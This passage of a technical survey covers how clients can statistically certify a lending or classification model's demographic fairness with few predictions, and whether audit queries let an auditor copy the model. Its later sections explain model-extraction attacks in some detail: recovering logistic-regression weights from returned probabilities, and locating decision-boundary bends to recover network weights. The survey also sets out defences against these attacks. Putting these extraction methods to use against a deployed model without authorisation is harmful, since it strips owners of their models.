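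### A sharper bound on the UTKFace result

Whether UTKFace failed for lack of data depends on the bound. A client can get a tighter bound from Hoeffding's inequality by applying it once, to the difference between two groups, instead of to each group separately.

Take any model whose true gap exceeds ε. Some particular pair of groups, a and b, has that gap, and the model can pass only if the test set makes the difference between those two look too small. The difference is itself a sum of independent terms, so the one-sided form of Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that it comes out too small by s or more:

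exp( −2s² / (1/m_a + 1/m_b) )

where m_a and m_b are the sizes of the two groups. The client sets this equal to δ, solves for s, and certifies the model if the empirical difference plus s is at most ε for every pair of groups. With groups of equal size, this takes

ln(1/δ) / (ε − empirical gap)²

people per group, or 1,199 instead of 3,506 in the first row of the table above. The number of groups has dropped out. This is legitimate, because δ limits the chance of certifying one fixed unfair model, and that model needs luck on one particular pair. What the client gives up is the stronger statement in Claim 1, that the rates of all groups are accurate at the same time. It would need that statement to rank the groups or to publish an error margin for each.

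Unlike Claim 1, this version also uses extra people from the larger group. If members of the majority are so easy to find that the client can query any number of them, it needs only 600 people from the minority.

Two other methods use the fact that an error rate near 10% varies less from sample to sample than one near 50%. Hoeffding's inequality makes no use of this. The Clopper–Pearson interval comes directly from the binomial distribution. It contains every true rate under which a count as extreme as the observed one would not be too unlikely. The client calculates a 95% interval for each group and subtracts the lower end of one from the upper end of the other. The normal approximation treats the difference between the two rates as a draw from a bell curve with standard error

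√( r_a(1 − r_a)/m_a + r_b(1 − r_b)/m_b )

where r_a and r_b are the two empirical rates. For δ = 0.05, the client adds 1.645 standard errors to the empirical gap.

The table applies all four to UTKFace. Segal and colleagues report only the overall accuracy and the gap, so the calculation assumes the smaller group has the higher error rate, with 250 errors in 2,263 photographs, compared with 497 in 5,039 for the larger group.

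| Method | Upper limit for the true gap | Certified at ε = 0.05? |
|---|---|---|
| Claim 1 | 0.074 | no |
| Hoeffding on the difference | 0.043 | yes |
| Clopper–Pearson for each group | 0.034 | yes |
| Normal approximation | 0.025 | yes |

Three of the four certify the model. The second needs no more assumptions than Claim 1, so the model failed because Claim 1's bound was loose, not because there was too little data.

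### When each method is valid

Hoeffding's inequality works at any sample size and for any quantity with known limits, including scores between 0 and 1. It requires that people are drawn independently from the population and that the model stays fixed. The Clopper–Pearson interval has the same requirements and applies only to outcomes with two values, such as right or wrong. Its error rate never exceeds the chosen level, but the interval is often wider than necessary.

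The normal approximation is valid only for large samples and can fail badly for small ones. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tests of language models in which each answer is right or wrong. With 100 questions, the normal 95% interval for a success rate contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. They consider the approximation sound for tests with thousands of questions but decline to name a safe minimum.

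Their other complaint, which matters more for fairness tests, is that the normal interval has zero width when the model makes no errors in the sample. Suppose a client tests 20 people from each group and finds no errors. The normal approximation puts the upper limit for the gap at zero, so the client certifies the model at any tolerance. A model with an error rate of 5.1% in one group and zero in the other would produce this result 35% of the time, although the client believes its δ is 5%.

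Clopper–Pearson handles this case correctly. With no errors in either group, it certifies the model at ε = 0.05 once there are 72 people in each. Claim 1 would still require 3,506, so for very accurate models Clopper–Pearson needs only a small fraction of the predictions.

A popular compromise is the Wilson interval, which starts from the normal approximation but keeps a nonzero width when the observed rate is 0 or 1. Bowyer and colleagues recommend it or a Bayesian interval for a single rate. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) also chooses Wilson for binary outcomes, after a comparison on simulated and real test results. The Wilson interval's error rate is only approximately right, so a client that needs a strict guarantee should prefer Clopper–Pearson.

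The client can count cases as a rough check on whether the normal approximation is adequate. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* uses the normal approximation only if each group contains at least 30 favorable and 30 unfavorable decisions, and otherwise uses its Bayesian test. UTKFace, with 250 and 497 errors, is well above this threshold.

None of these methods handles repeated records of the same person. Bowyer and colleagues simulated tests with several questions about each text and found that intervals that ignored this grouping were too narrow. CelebA raises the same problem because it has many photographs of each celebrity. A client can avoid it by using one record per person.

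Auditors often use regression to compare groups after adjusting for legitimate factors such as risk, but Huang and Hooker show that the usual standard errors are then wrong. The formulas for them assume random noise in the outcome, while a pricing model always returns the same price for the same profile. In the prices of 34 car insurers in Illinois, the correct standard errors differed from the usual ones by a factor of up to 2.6, in either direction. A plain comparison of two approval rates doesn't have this problem, because all its randomness comes from which people are sampled.

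### Choosing the sample size in advance

Under the normal approximation, a client can plan for both errors with one formula. If β is the accepted chance of refusing a fair model, the number of people per group is

(z₁₋δ + z₁₋β)² × (r_a(1 − r_a) + r_b(1 − r_b)) / (ε − true gap)²

where z₁₋δ is the point on the bell curve with a share δ above it (1.645 for 5%, 1.282 for 10%). The client has to guess the true gap and the two rates, usually from a small pilot study. Huang and Hooker give essentially this formula. It considers only the nearer of the two limits, −ε and ε, which goes wrong for a model with no gap at all, because such a model can fail on either side. For a lender that approves 30% of both groups, it gives 1,439 people per group for a 90% chance of passing, but the real chance is 80%. Replacing β with β/2 fixes this and gives about 1,800.

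The next table compares the methods for a lender that approves 30% of one group and slightly more of the other. It shows how many people the test needs in each group for the model to pass 90% of the time, with ε = δ = 0.05.

| True gap | Claim 1 | Hoeffding on the difference | Normal approximation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6,500 | 3,100 | 1,800 |
| 0.01 | 9,000 | 4,100 | 2,300 |
| 0.02 | 16,000 | 7,300 | 4,100 |
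| 0.04 | 145,000 | 66,000 | 37,000 |

Claim 1 needs about four times as many predictions as the normal approximation throughout. With thousands of people and rates near 30%, the approximation is accurate, so a client that pays for every prediction has little reason to use Claim 1. But even the method that needs the fewest predictions requires a large sample when a lender's true gap is close to the tolerance. For example, a model with a gap of 0.04 meets a tolerance of 0.05, but proving it takes 74,000 people.

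In *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits*, Singh, Xia and colleagues (2023) work out similar formulas for other measures. Their test presumes that the model is fair, which they think suits outside auditors, but they suggest reversing the presumption for internal audits that aim to show fairness. Their example is a model that predicts income from US census survey data. Comparing its true positive rates takes about 1.6 times as many people as comparing its approval rates because, as in the search for young repayers, only people with a positive outcome count. If a tenth of a group repays, the variance is ten times as large as it would be if everyone did.

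Singh and colleagues also show that the client makes the best use of a fixed budget by sampling each group in proportion to the standard deviation of its outcomes, which doesn't always mean equal groups. If the model is wrong about 17% of experienced workers and 26% of young ones, the best split is 46% to 54%, which is only slightly better than equal groups. The gain becomes worthwhile when one group's rate is close to zero and the other's is not, because a rate near zero takes few people to measure.

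## Testing with fewer predictions

A client that can't get tens of thousands of predictions may still be able to run a test. It can check the results as they arrive and stop once they are clear, use a method designed for small groups, or have the model owner carry out most of the test.

### Why repeated checks break a fixed-sample test

Suppose a client tests 500 people from each group, gets an undecided result, adds another 500 and tests again. If a model's gap is exactly at the tolerance, a test using the normal approximation with δ = 0.05 passes it 5% of the time at any single sample size. If the client tests at ten equally spaced sample sizes, the chance that the model passes at least once is about 17%.

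A client that can check the estimate any number of times, and stops only when the result is favorable, is practically certain to get a wrong result eventually, because the estimate keeps changing by chance. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) explains this for ordinary significance tests. Repeated checking also raises error rates with realistic amounts of data. *Always Valid Inference* (2015) found error rates more than double the intended level at 10,000 observations. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) simulated 1,000 surveys in which the factor under test had no effect, and checked the results after every ten respondents from 100 to 2,500. The usual tests produced far too many false positives, while a test designed for constant checking kept its false positive rate below 5%.

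### A bettor's wealth as evidence

Tests that allow constant checking often work like a series of bets. Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, imagine a bettor who doubts that a model is fair and starts with a wealth of 1. In each round, the client queries the model on one older and one young applicant. Before seeing the decisions, the bettor chooses a stake λ between −1 and 1. The round then multiplies the bettor's wealth by

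1 + λ(Y₀ − Y₁)

where Y₀ is 1 if the model approves the older applicant and 0 if it doesn't, and Y₁ is the same for the young one. With λ = 0.4, wealth rises by 40% if the model approves only the older applicant, falls by 40% if it approves only the young one, and otherwise stays the same.

If the model approves both groups at the same rate, no stake makes a profit on average. The chance of ever reaching a wealth of 20 is then at most 1 in 20. If it were higher, the bettor could quit at 20 and end up with more than 1 on average, which is impossible in a fair game where wealth can't fall below zero. This result, called Ville's inequality, means that a client who accuses the lender when the wealth reaches 1/α will accuse a fair lender with probability at most α.

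That probability covers the entire run, so the client may check the wealth after every round. *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) stresses that a tester may stop at any time and for any reason, including running out of money.

Now suppose the lender approves 50% of older applicants and 30% of young ones. The model approves only the older applicant in 35% of rounds and only the young one in 15%. With λ = 0.4, the bettor's wealth reaches 20 after 75 to 80 rounds on average. A real bettor doesn't know the best stake, so the algorithm of Chugg and colleagues starts λ at zero and adjusts it after each round. The game stays fair because each stake depends only on earlier results.

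A client that has to stop before its wealth reaches 20 can draw one random number U between 0 and 1 and accuse the lender if its wealth is at least U/α. With a wealth of 8 and α = 0.05, the chance of an accusation is 40%. The error rate stays below α, but a regulator would have trouble defending a finding that depended on a random draw.

### Adding a tolerance and certifying a model

In the basic game, the null hypothesis is that the groups have equal rates. The test limits the chance of wrongly calling a fair model unfair, but a bettor's failure to build up large winnings doesn't show that the model is fair.

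To allow for a tolerance, Chugg and colleagues split the starting money between two games, with payoffs

1 + λ(Y₀ − Y₁ − ε) and 1 + λ(Y₁ − Y₀ − ε)

The wealth in each game starts at 1, and the client accuses the lender if either game's wealth reaches 2/α. The expected number of rounds is roughly proportional to 1/(Δ − ε)² times a logarithmic factor, where Δ is the true gap.

This part of their paper mistakenly lets λ be negative. If the true gap is zero, a negative stake wins on average in both games, so the bettor would eventually conclude that a perfectly fair lender is unfair. Restricting λ to zero or more fixes this.

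To certify a model, the client makes the opposite bets. It plays two games, with payoffs 1 + λ(ε − (Y₀ − Y₁)) and 1 + λ(ε − (Y₁ − Y₀)), again with no negative stakes, and certifies the model once its wealth in both games has reached 1/δ. If the gap exceeds ε, at least one game loses money on average, so the chance of a wrong certificate is at most δ. *Equivalence testing with data-dependent and post-hoc equivalence margins* (2026) studies sequential tests of whether a difference lies within a margin. In its simulations with normally distributed data, a test based on likelihood ratios gave up to 54% more evidence on average than a pair of one-sided tests.

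The client can also bet against every possible value of the gap at once and keep the values that the bets have not refuted. These values form an interval that is valid after every query, so the client can check each time whether the model is certified as fair, shown to be unfair or still undecided. *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (2026) uses this method to audit data labels.

The number of predictions saved by stopping early depends on the model. A bettor with the best stake needs about 160 pairs on average to show that the lender with rates of 50% and 30% exceeds a tolerance of 0.05. A client that had planned a fixed test of thousands of people would avoid nearly all of the planned predictions.

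Certifying a model whose gap is close to the tolerance still takes many predictions. For approval rates of 34% and 30%, with ε = δ = 0.05, the betting test needs about 26,000 pairs on average, even with the best stake. The fixed test under the normal approximation needed 37,000 people per group for a 90% chance of passing. About one betting run in five would need more than that, so a client with a strict limit on predictions may prefer the fixed test. Halving the margin between the gap and the tolerance still quadruples the number of predictions.

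### What the betting experiments saved

Chugg and colleagues tried their basic test on models trained on credit defaults, US census records and synthetic health insurance data. The gaps were 0.034, 0.09 and 0.06. (Their main text gives the census gap as about 1.1, which is impossible for a difference between two rates. The appendix has the right figure.)

They compared the betting test with a permutation test, which shuffles the group labels to see how large a gap chance alone would produce. An auditor might repeat the permutation test after every batch, either without correction or with a correction that makes the threshold stricter each time (α/2 for the first batch, α/4 for the next, and so on). Betting nearly always detected the unfair model sooner than the corrected version. The uncorrected version was faster in a few cases, but only where it flagged fair models as unfair more than half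 the time.

They show these savings in plots and give no overall percentage. All the comparisons measure how fast a test detects unfairness, so they don't show how much a client would save on a certificate.

### Groups with only a few members

Stopping early doesn't help when a group has only a dozen people in the data. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* addresses this case with a test that compares each subgroup's approval rate with everyone else's. For groups too small for the normal approximation, the test starts by treating all combinations of the two rates as equally likely, updates this assumption with the data, and draws many possible pairs of rates from the resulting distribution. The middle 95% of the differences within these pairs form an interval, and the test reports a violation if the interval excludes zero.

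The table shows both intervals for four subgroups in Adult Income, where a "favorable" decision is a prediction of high income.

| Subgroup | People | Normal approximation | Bayesian interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Girls under 18 of "other" race | 2 | −0.204 to −0.192 | −0.190 to 0.488 |
| Asian or Pacific Islander men over 65 | 12 | −0.271 to 0.041 | −0.176 to 0.176 |
| White women over 65 | 210 | −0.182 to −0.123 | −0.174 to −0.115 |
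| Black people | 1,522 | −0.130 to −0.097 | −0.127 to −0.097 |

The normal approximation gives a precise and significant disadvantage for a group of two girls because the model predicted a low income for both, which makes the estimated variation within the group zero. Bootstrapping, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the same data, gives exactly the same interval. The Bayesian interval is wide, reflecting how little can be learned from two people. For the two larger groups, the methods nearly agree.

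The exact point at which the test switches methods makes little difference. Over 20 random splits of Adult Income, the test reported 1,159 violations when it required only one case of each kind for the normal approximation, and 1,097 when it required either 30 or 1,000.

The paper also calculates how extreme the treatment of a small group must be before the test can detect it. If a model refuses 30% of the population, it must refuse at least six members of a group of ten for the test to detect a difference. If it refuses half the population, it must refuse at least nine of the ten. If it refuses 90%, the test can't detect a difference in a group of fewer than 35 people, even if the model refuses all of them. Ferrara calls this the resolution limit of fairness.

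The Bayesian method better reflects the uncertainty in results for small groups, but it presumes fairness, so finding no violation in a small group does not certify that the model is fair. A client could certify fairness by requiring the same intervals to lie within the tolerance, but this takes more people. Suppose approval rates are near 30%, the comparison group is unlimited and the empirical gap is exactly zero. Even then, a 90% interval fits within ±0.05 only once the small group has about 230 members.

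A client that tests many subgroups also has to adjust for the number of tests. If it tests fifty subgroups at the 5% level, it should expect two or three false findings of unfairness even when the model treats all of them alike.

### Having the owner do most of the evaluation

Sometimes the client has enough people for the test, but evaluating the model on each one is expensive. The client may have to pay for every query or hire someone to judge whether each output is correct. An interactive proof moves most of this work to the owner without requiring the client to trust it. In *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation*, Couteau, Melissaris and Paris (2026) design such proofs for claims of the form "the model approves 30% of applicants".

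The client chooses how far the true rate may be from the claim. Suppose the claim should pass if it is off by at most 0.01 and must fail if it is off by more than 0.06. The difference between these limits is g, here 0.05. Between the limits, either result is acceptable. The simplest version of the proof is a spot check:

1. The client draws fresh records from the population and sends them to the owner. With an error of at most 2.5% for this step, the formula 8 ln(2/0.025)/g² gives 14,023 records.
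2. The owner runs the model on all of them and returns every decision.
3. The client calculates the approval rate in these decisions and rejects the claim if it is more than 0.035 away from 30%.
4. The client picks 300 of the records at random, queries the model on them itself, and rejects the claim if any decision differs from the owner's.

Suppose the true approval rate is slightly above 36%. The rate among the 14,023 applicants is then very likely to be at least 34.75%, but the owner has to report at most 33.5% to pass step 3, so it must falsify at least 1.25% of the decisions, or about 175. Each recheck has at least a 1.25% chance of finding a falsified decision, so the chance that all 300 miss is at most about 2.3%. Adding the 2.5% allowed for sampling error, the false claim passes less than 5% of the time.

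Halving g quadruples the number of records and the owner's work, because both grow with 1/g². The client's rechecks only double, because an owner with a false claim must falsify a share of the answers proportional to g. Couteau and colleagues prove that in general the client needs at least about 1/g rechecks. They also show that a protocol with so few queries can't guarantee that an honest owner passes.

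The rechecks are useful only if the real model answers them. If the lender's server answers them, a dishonest lender can recognize the records from step 1 and repeat its false answers. The client needs a way to prevent this, such as a commitment. Step 1 also gives the lender the test data, which the client may have wanted to keep secret.

When people judge the outputs, the client's judges may honestly disagree with the owner's. If their scores differ by κ on average, the protocol still works, but the usable difference shrinks from g to g − 2κ. With g = 0.05 and κ = 0.02, the usable difference falls to 0.01, and the test needs 25 times as many records.

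### Four claims for demographic parity

Each proof covers a share of the whole population, but demographic parity compares rates within groups. A group's approval rate is the share of all applicants who belong to the group and are approved, divided by the share who belong to the group. Comparing two groups therefore requires four claims. Equalized odds requires eight, because it compares the groups separately for each true outcome.

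In the invented bank of Bargh and colleagues, young workers are 25% of all applicants and approved young workers are 7.5%, so the approval rate for young workers is 30%. If the 7.5% figure is really 8.5%, the rate is 34%, so an error of one percentage point in the claim becomes an error of four points in the rate. For a group that makes up 2% of applicants, it would become an error of fifty points. Claims about rare groups therefore need a much smaller g, and the number of records needed grows with the inverse square of g. A client that can draw records from each group separately avoids this problem and needs only one claim per group.

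### Why the client still needs real records

The client needs about 1/g² fresh records from the population, however much the owner helps. Couteau and colleagues prove this by comparing two populations whose true rates differ by 2g, so that the claim should pass in one and fail in the other. In the population where the claim is false, a cheating owner can behave exactly as an honest owner would in the population where it is true. The client therefore can't use the owner's messages to distinguish the two populations and has to rely on its own records.

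The theorem shows how the number of records grows, but it requires far fewer than the protocol uses. For rates between 30% and 70%, g = 0.05 and a total error of 5%, it requires only about 35 records, compared with 14,023 in the spot check. A better protocol might therefore need far fewer records, but halving g would still quadruple the number.

The theorem doesn't apply to rates close to 0 or 1. If the owner claims that its model never makes a certain mistake, the client can test the model on 60 people and reject the claim if the model makes that mistake even once. A model that makes the mistake for more than 5% of people would pass this test less than 5% of the time.

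### Generated test data

A client can avoid collecting so many records by using a generator, a program that turns a string of random bits into an artificial applicant. The client sends the owner a short seed from which both can produce the same records. The owner generates and evaluates all of them, while the client generates only those it rechecks. The client therefore uses about 1/g records instead of about 1/g².

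But the result then holds only for the generator's population. Suppose the probability of any event differs by at most τ between the generated and the real population. A claim about a share of all applicants is then off by at most τ. A rate within a group can be off by up to

2τ / (β − τ)

where β is the group's share of the generated population. With τ = 0.01, the approval rate of a group that makes up 25% of applicants can be off by 0.083, which is more than a tolerance of 0.05. For a group of 2%, the formula gives 2, so it guarantees nothing. Couteau and colleagues also warn that generators may represent minorities poorly, and their protocols don't measure τ. Measuring it may again take a large amount of real data, so generated records suit a fairness test only if someone has already established that the generator is accurate for the groups in question.

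### One evaluation for many auditors

With generated data, several auditors can also share the owner's work. The parties first fix the model, the generator, the claims to be tested and a rule for turning a public number into seeds. They then wait for a number that nobody can predict or influence, such as a lottery result. This number determines the test set, which anyone can reproduce.

The owner evaluates the model on this set once, and any number of auditors can then each recheck about 1/g records from it. The set must be large enough for all the claims, but its size grows only logarithmically with their number. With g = 0.05 and a 2.5% error probability for the sampling, one claim requires 14,023 records and a hundred claims require 28,760.

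The lottery replaces only the choice of records. Each auditor must still privately choose at random which ones to recheck, and the owner must give its answers before it learns that choice. With real data, the auditors could share the work only if they all trusted one party to collect and publish the records, which Couteau and colleagues consider a much less reasonable assumption.

The proofs also assume that the model was fixed before anyone knew the test set. If the owner could change the model after the lottery picked the 14,023 records, they could tune it to do well on those records, and every recheck would still match the model's answers. Even if the owner is honest, the client needs a new proof whenever the model, the generator or the rule for judging outputs changes.

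## What the predictions reveal about the model

In most of the tests described so far, the client sees the model's decisions, and a model owner can object that this gives the model away. The objection has three premises:

1. A reliable test needs thousands of predictions.
2. The client has to see every prediction, and each one carries information about the model.
3. A few thousand predictions are enough to copy the model.

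If all three hold, anyone who can test a model can also copy it. Rebuilding a model, or a close imitation, from its answers is called model extraction. A copy helps competitors, and it also lets applicants work out which changes to an application would turn a refusal into an approval.

Certifying that a model is ε-fair usually takes thousands of predictions. With ε = δ = 0.05, a lender that approves 30% of each group needs 3,600 to 13,000 predictions, depending on the method, for a 90% chance of passing. A client can expose a very unfair lender with a few hundred. Whether thousands of predictions are enough to copy the model depends on the kind of model and on what it returns.

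### Models that return scores

Suppose the lender uses logistic regression with 50 features and returns p, the estimated probability that an applicant will repay. The model gives each feature x a weight w, adds a constant b, and converts the sum into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w₁x₁ + … + w₅₀x₅₀ + b))

The client can undo the conversion:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = w₁x₁ + … + w₅₀x₅₀ + b

The client knows p and the features, so each prediction gives it a linear equation in the model's 51 unknown parameters, and 51 independent equations determine them all. For example, if the client raises an applicant's income by $1,000, changes nothing else, and sees p go from 60% to 65%, the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), have risen from 0.405 to 0.619. The weight on income is therefore 0.214 per $1,000.

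In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016), Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues used this attack on models they had trained themselves. It took 41 queries on average and 113 at most, and the copies agreed with the originals on every input the researchers tried. At Google's prices then, a copy cost less than ten cents.

A client can recover the model from its predictions on random inputs, or on ordinary test records if they vary enough in every feature. A client testing the lender's 50-feature model would recover all of it before collecting 2% of the predictions needed for a certificate, so the owner's objection is correct for this kind of model.

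### Models that return only yes or no

A sequence of n yes-or-no predictions can take 2ⁿ forms, so it can distinguish at most 2ⁿ models and reveals at most n bits of information. A test with 7,000 predictions reveals at most 7,000 bits, or 875 bytes. A neural network with a million 16-bit weights contains 16 million bits, so the test can't determine its weights.

In practice, each answer usually carries less than one bit of information. If the lender approves 30% of applicants, the average is at most 0.88 bits. If the client could already guess 90% of the decisions correctly from its knowledge of lending, the average is at most 0.47 bits.

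But the bit count rules out only exact copying, and only of large models. The 51 numbers in the logistic regression take up 1,632 bits at 32 bits each, well within what 7,000 answers can carry. Ajarra and Basu (2026), in *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes*, measure leakage by how much the answers shorten the list of models the owner might have. If 1,000 candidates were possible beforehand and 20 still fit the answers, the client has learned log₂(1000/20), or about 5.6 bits. A competitor that knows how lenders usually build their models starts with a much shorter list than every possible setting of a million weights.

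A competitor may also be satisfied with an imitation, which it can train on the applications it submitted and the decisions it received. As a rough rule from learning theory, an imitation of a linear model disagrees with the original on a fraction of cases about equal to the number of weights divided by the number of training records. With 51 weights and 7,000 records, that is 0.7%. No comparable rule gives a useful figure for a network with millions of weights, but a much simpler model may still predict most of such a network's decisions.

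### How many queries copying takes

The table shows what researchers needed in practice. The figures for linear models and for networks with one hidden layer are averages from Tramèr and colleagues. The figures for deeper networks come from *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (Ito, Miura and Todo, 2026).

| Model | What it returns | Queries | Agreement with the original |
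|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, two classes | probabilities | 41 | 100% |
| Linear, two classes | labels | 827 | over 99% |
| Network with one hidden layer of 20 neurons | probabilities | 5,410 | over 99.9% |
| Network with one hidden layer of 20 neurons | labels | 108,200 | 99.2% |
| Network with four hidden layers of 16 neurons | labels | 5.3 billion | over 98% |
| Network with six hidden layers of 16 neurons | labels | 106 billion | over 99% |

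A test that collects several thousand predictions provides more than enough data to copy a linear model, even if the model returns only labels. It can also provide enough to copy a small network that returns probabilities. The method that Ito and colleagues use needs far more predictions, even though their networks are tiny by current standards.

Ito and colleagues' method aims to recover the weights themselves, which is harder than imitating the model. The attacker changes an input in very small steps to find the exact places where the label switches. Each neuron bends the boundary between labels where it turns on or off, so the attacker can work out the weights, layer by layer, from the positions of these bends. The method recovered every neuron that was active more than 1% of the time, with hardly any error in the hidden layers. On the smaller network, which has about 13,500 weights, the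 attack took nearly 400,000 queries per weight. At the price Amazon charged per prediction in 2016, the whole attack would cost about $530,000.

This method fails on some networks. *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025) shows that in deeper networks, making certain neurons switch can take exponentially many queries. If a neuron never switches, queries cannot separate its weights from those of the next layer. A copy may still behave like the original, because a neuron that is always on adds only a linear term, which the copy can merge into the next layer.

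### Typical records and chosen inputs

A test of approval rates needs only decisions on people drawn from the population. Ito and colleagues assume much more, namely that the attacker knows the number of layers and neurons, can submit any list of numbers as an input, and gets answers computed with high precision. A loan application that accepts only whole dollars and plausible ages would probably stop the attack.

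It wouldn't stop imitation. Tramèr and colleagues got much better copies of linear models by choosing inputs close to where the decision changes, but for small networks that returned only labels, this was hardly better than picking inputs at random. Their copies of models with more than two classes also matched the originals better on realistic records than on random inputs, probably because few realistic records lie close to a decision boundary. A copy trained on test records is therefore most accurate on realistic applicants, who are the ones a competitor mainly cares about.

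Restricting the client to typical records rules out some other tests. For example, to test whether a postcode affects decisions, a client needs pairs of applications that differ only in the postcode.

### What the owner can do

The simplest defence is to return decisions without scores. For linear models, this raised the number of queries needed for an exact copy from 41 to about 2,050. A test of approval or error rates is unaffected because it doesn't use scores, but a client can no longer compare average scores or prices.

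Rounding the scores is a weaker defence. When Tramèr and colleagues rounded probabilities to four or five decimal places, their attack on logistic models worked as well as before. With two or three places, the attack got worse but still did far better than one using labels alone. Rounding also has little effect on the fairness test. A score rounded to two decimal places is off by at most 0.005, so the difference between two groups' average scores is off by at most 0.01, and usually by much less because the errors partly cancel.

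A limit on the number of queries can hurt an honest client more than a copier. If the lender allows 500 queries, split into 250 people per group with approval rates near 30%, the normal approximation adds 0.067 to the empirical gap, so no such model can be certified at ε = 0.05. Yet 500 queries are almost ten times what it takes to copy the logistic regression from its scores. A limit works better for networks that return only labels, where 10,000 queries are enough for many tests but less than a tenth of what Tramèr and colleagues used on their small networks. The owner also has to stop competitors from getting around the limit by opening several accounts.

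The last defence is to add noise. Suppose the lender reverses each decision with probability q, independently of everything else. A group with a true approval rate r then shows a rate of

q + (1 − 2q) × r

so every difference between groups shrinks by the factor 1 − 2q. The client can correct for this if it knows q, but its margin shrinks by the same factor, and the formula for the sample size squares the margin. The test therefore needs

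1 / (1 − 2q)²

times as many people. If the client doesn't know about the noise, it may certify an unfair model. With q = 0.1, a true gap of 0.06 looks like 0.048, which is below a tolerance of 0.05.

Noise also reduces the information in each answer, but the larger test makes up for most of this loss. The next table applies Claim 1 to two groups, with ε = δ = 0.05 and an assumed empirical gap of zero after correction for the noise.

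| Decisions reversed | People per group | Most that all the answers can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| none | 3,506 | 7,012 bits |
| 10% | 5,478 | 5,818 bits |
| 25% | 14,023 | 5,293 bits |
| 40% | 87,641 | 5,092 bits |

By adding noise, the lender can reduce the total by at most about 28% if the test is to stay equally reliable. At least by this measure, noise therefore does little to prevent copying while still allowing the test. It probably protects better against attacks that have to locate a boundary precisely.

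The lender must also give the same noisy answer whenever it receives the same application, or the client can submit it many times and take the most common answer. The client may still get around this by varying the application slightly. Ajarra and Basu use the same method to protect an auditor from an owner who falsifies answers. For each query, their auditor submits many similar ones and takes the most common result. If the chance of a misleading answer is β, the number of repetitions grows with 1/(1 − 2β)², the same factor as above.

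The lender also has to choose whether to add noise to its decisions about real customers. If it does, it refuses some good applicants at random, but if it doesn't, the client isn't testing the service that customers get.

Training a model with differential privacy protects the people in the training data, but it doesn't protect the model from being copied. Tramèr and colleagues illustrate this with a training method that ignores its data and sets every weight to zero, which is perfectly private but produces a model that anyone can copy.

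### Is auditing cheaper than learning the model?

Two groups of researchers have compared how many queries it takes to audit a model with how many it takes to learn it. Yan and Zhang (2022), in *Active Fairness Auditing*, consider an auditor who knows the population and the type of model, but not the weights, and wants to estimate the demographic parity gap to within ε. Random sampling takes on the order of 1/ε² queries for any model. Learning a linear model with d features takes on the order of d × log(1/ε) queries under favourable conditions, which is fewer if d is small and the auditor wants high precision.

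The method for linear models uses binary search and assumes that each group's features follow a bell-shaped distribution. The auditor varies one feature at a time, halving the interval in which the decision changes until it has located the change precisely. It uses the positions of these changes to work out the weights that matter, then calculates the approval rate from those weights. With 50 features, the method's formula gives about 1,340 queries to estimate one group's approval rate to within 0.05, and about 1,620 to estimate it to within 0.005. With random sampling, the same gain in precision would multiply the number of queries by a hundred.

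For linear models under these assumptions, Yan and Zhang prove that no method can use many fewer queries than the smaller of d and 1/ε². They prove a similar limit for complex models in general, though only for the least favourable population. So when a model is much more complex than 1/ε², random sampling is close to the best possible audit, and it needs far fewer queries than learning the model. When a model is simple and the auditor wants high precision, the known audit that needs the fewest queries is to learn the model, so testing conflicts most with secrecy for simple models.

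The number of queries can be a poor guide to what an audit reveals. Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri (2022), in *XAudit*, study audits in which the owner explains each decision. One kind of explanation is a counterfactual, the most similar input that would have received the opposite decision. Suppose a lender looks only at income and debt. It refuses an applicant with an income of $40,000 and a debt of $20,000, and explains that the closest successful application would have had an income of $43,000 and a debt of $16,000. If the model is linear, the change from one to the other points in the direction of the weights, here 3 for income and −4 for debt. The second application lies on the boundary, so the lender approves anyone for whom

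3 × income − 4 × debt ≥ 65

with both amounts in thousands of dollars. A single explanation has revealed the entire decision rule.

Yadav and colleagues use such explanations to check whether a feature affects a model's decisions, which takes only one query for a linear model. An auditor without explanations can submit random pairs of applications that differ only in that feature. If the feature changes the decision in more than 5% of pairs, a sample of 60 pairs will include at least one such change with about 95% probability. That audit takes 120 queries but reveals at most 120 bits about the model.

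Other explanations reveal less. An "anchor" describes a range of inputs that all get the same decision. In the worst case, the auditor learns nothing from it beyond the decision itself. For a decision tree, the owner can show the sequence of questions that led to the decision. Auditing the tree may then take about as many queries as it has nodes, by which point the auditor has seen most of it.

### Answers that hide the individual decisions

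The owner can withhold individual decisions from the client, because demographic parity depends only on the difference between two approval rates. The claim that the client has to see every prediction is therefore the weakest part of the owner's objection. Ajarra and Basu propose that the auditor submit one person from each group and receive only the difference between the two decisions. The answer is 1 if the model approves only the first person, −1 if it approves only the second, and 0 if it treats both alike. The average of these answers estimates the gap in approval rates. The betting test of Chugg and colleagues could use these answers unchanged, because its payoffs depend only on the difference between the two decisions.

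If the model approves 30% of each group, the two decisions in a pair carry up to 1.76 bits and their difference carries up to 1.40, so returning only the difference reduces the maximum disclosure by only about a fifth. A difference of 1 or −1 also reveals both decisions. A client that can choose the pairs could therefore pair a person it knows to be approved with everyone in the other group and learn each decision. Ajarra and Basu prevent this by requiring the auditor to fix the rule for forming pairs in advance and draw the pairs at random.

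They also prove that finding a small set of such queries that would identify the model among a list of candidates is computationally hard in general. This difficulty is weak protection against a competitor, who needs neither the smallest set of queries nor an exact copy.

The owner can reveal much less by releasing only the number of approvals in each group. With 3,506 people per group, the two counts carry at most 24 bits, compared with 7,012 for the individual decisions, and the test of demographic parity works just as well. A verdict of "certified", "shown unfair" or "undecided" carries at most 1.6 bits, and secure computation can produce it without showing anyone the predictions. Segal and colleagues design their system so that the regulator can certify a model without learning it.

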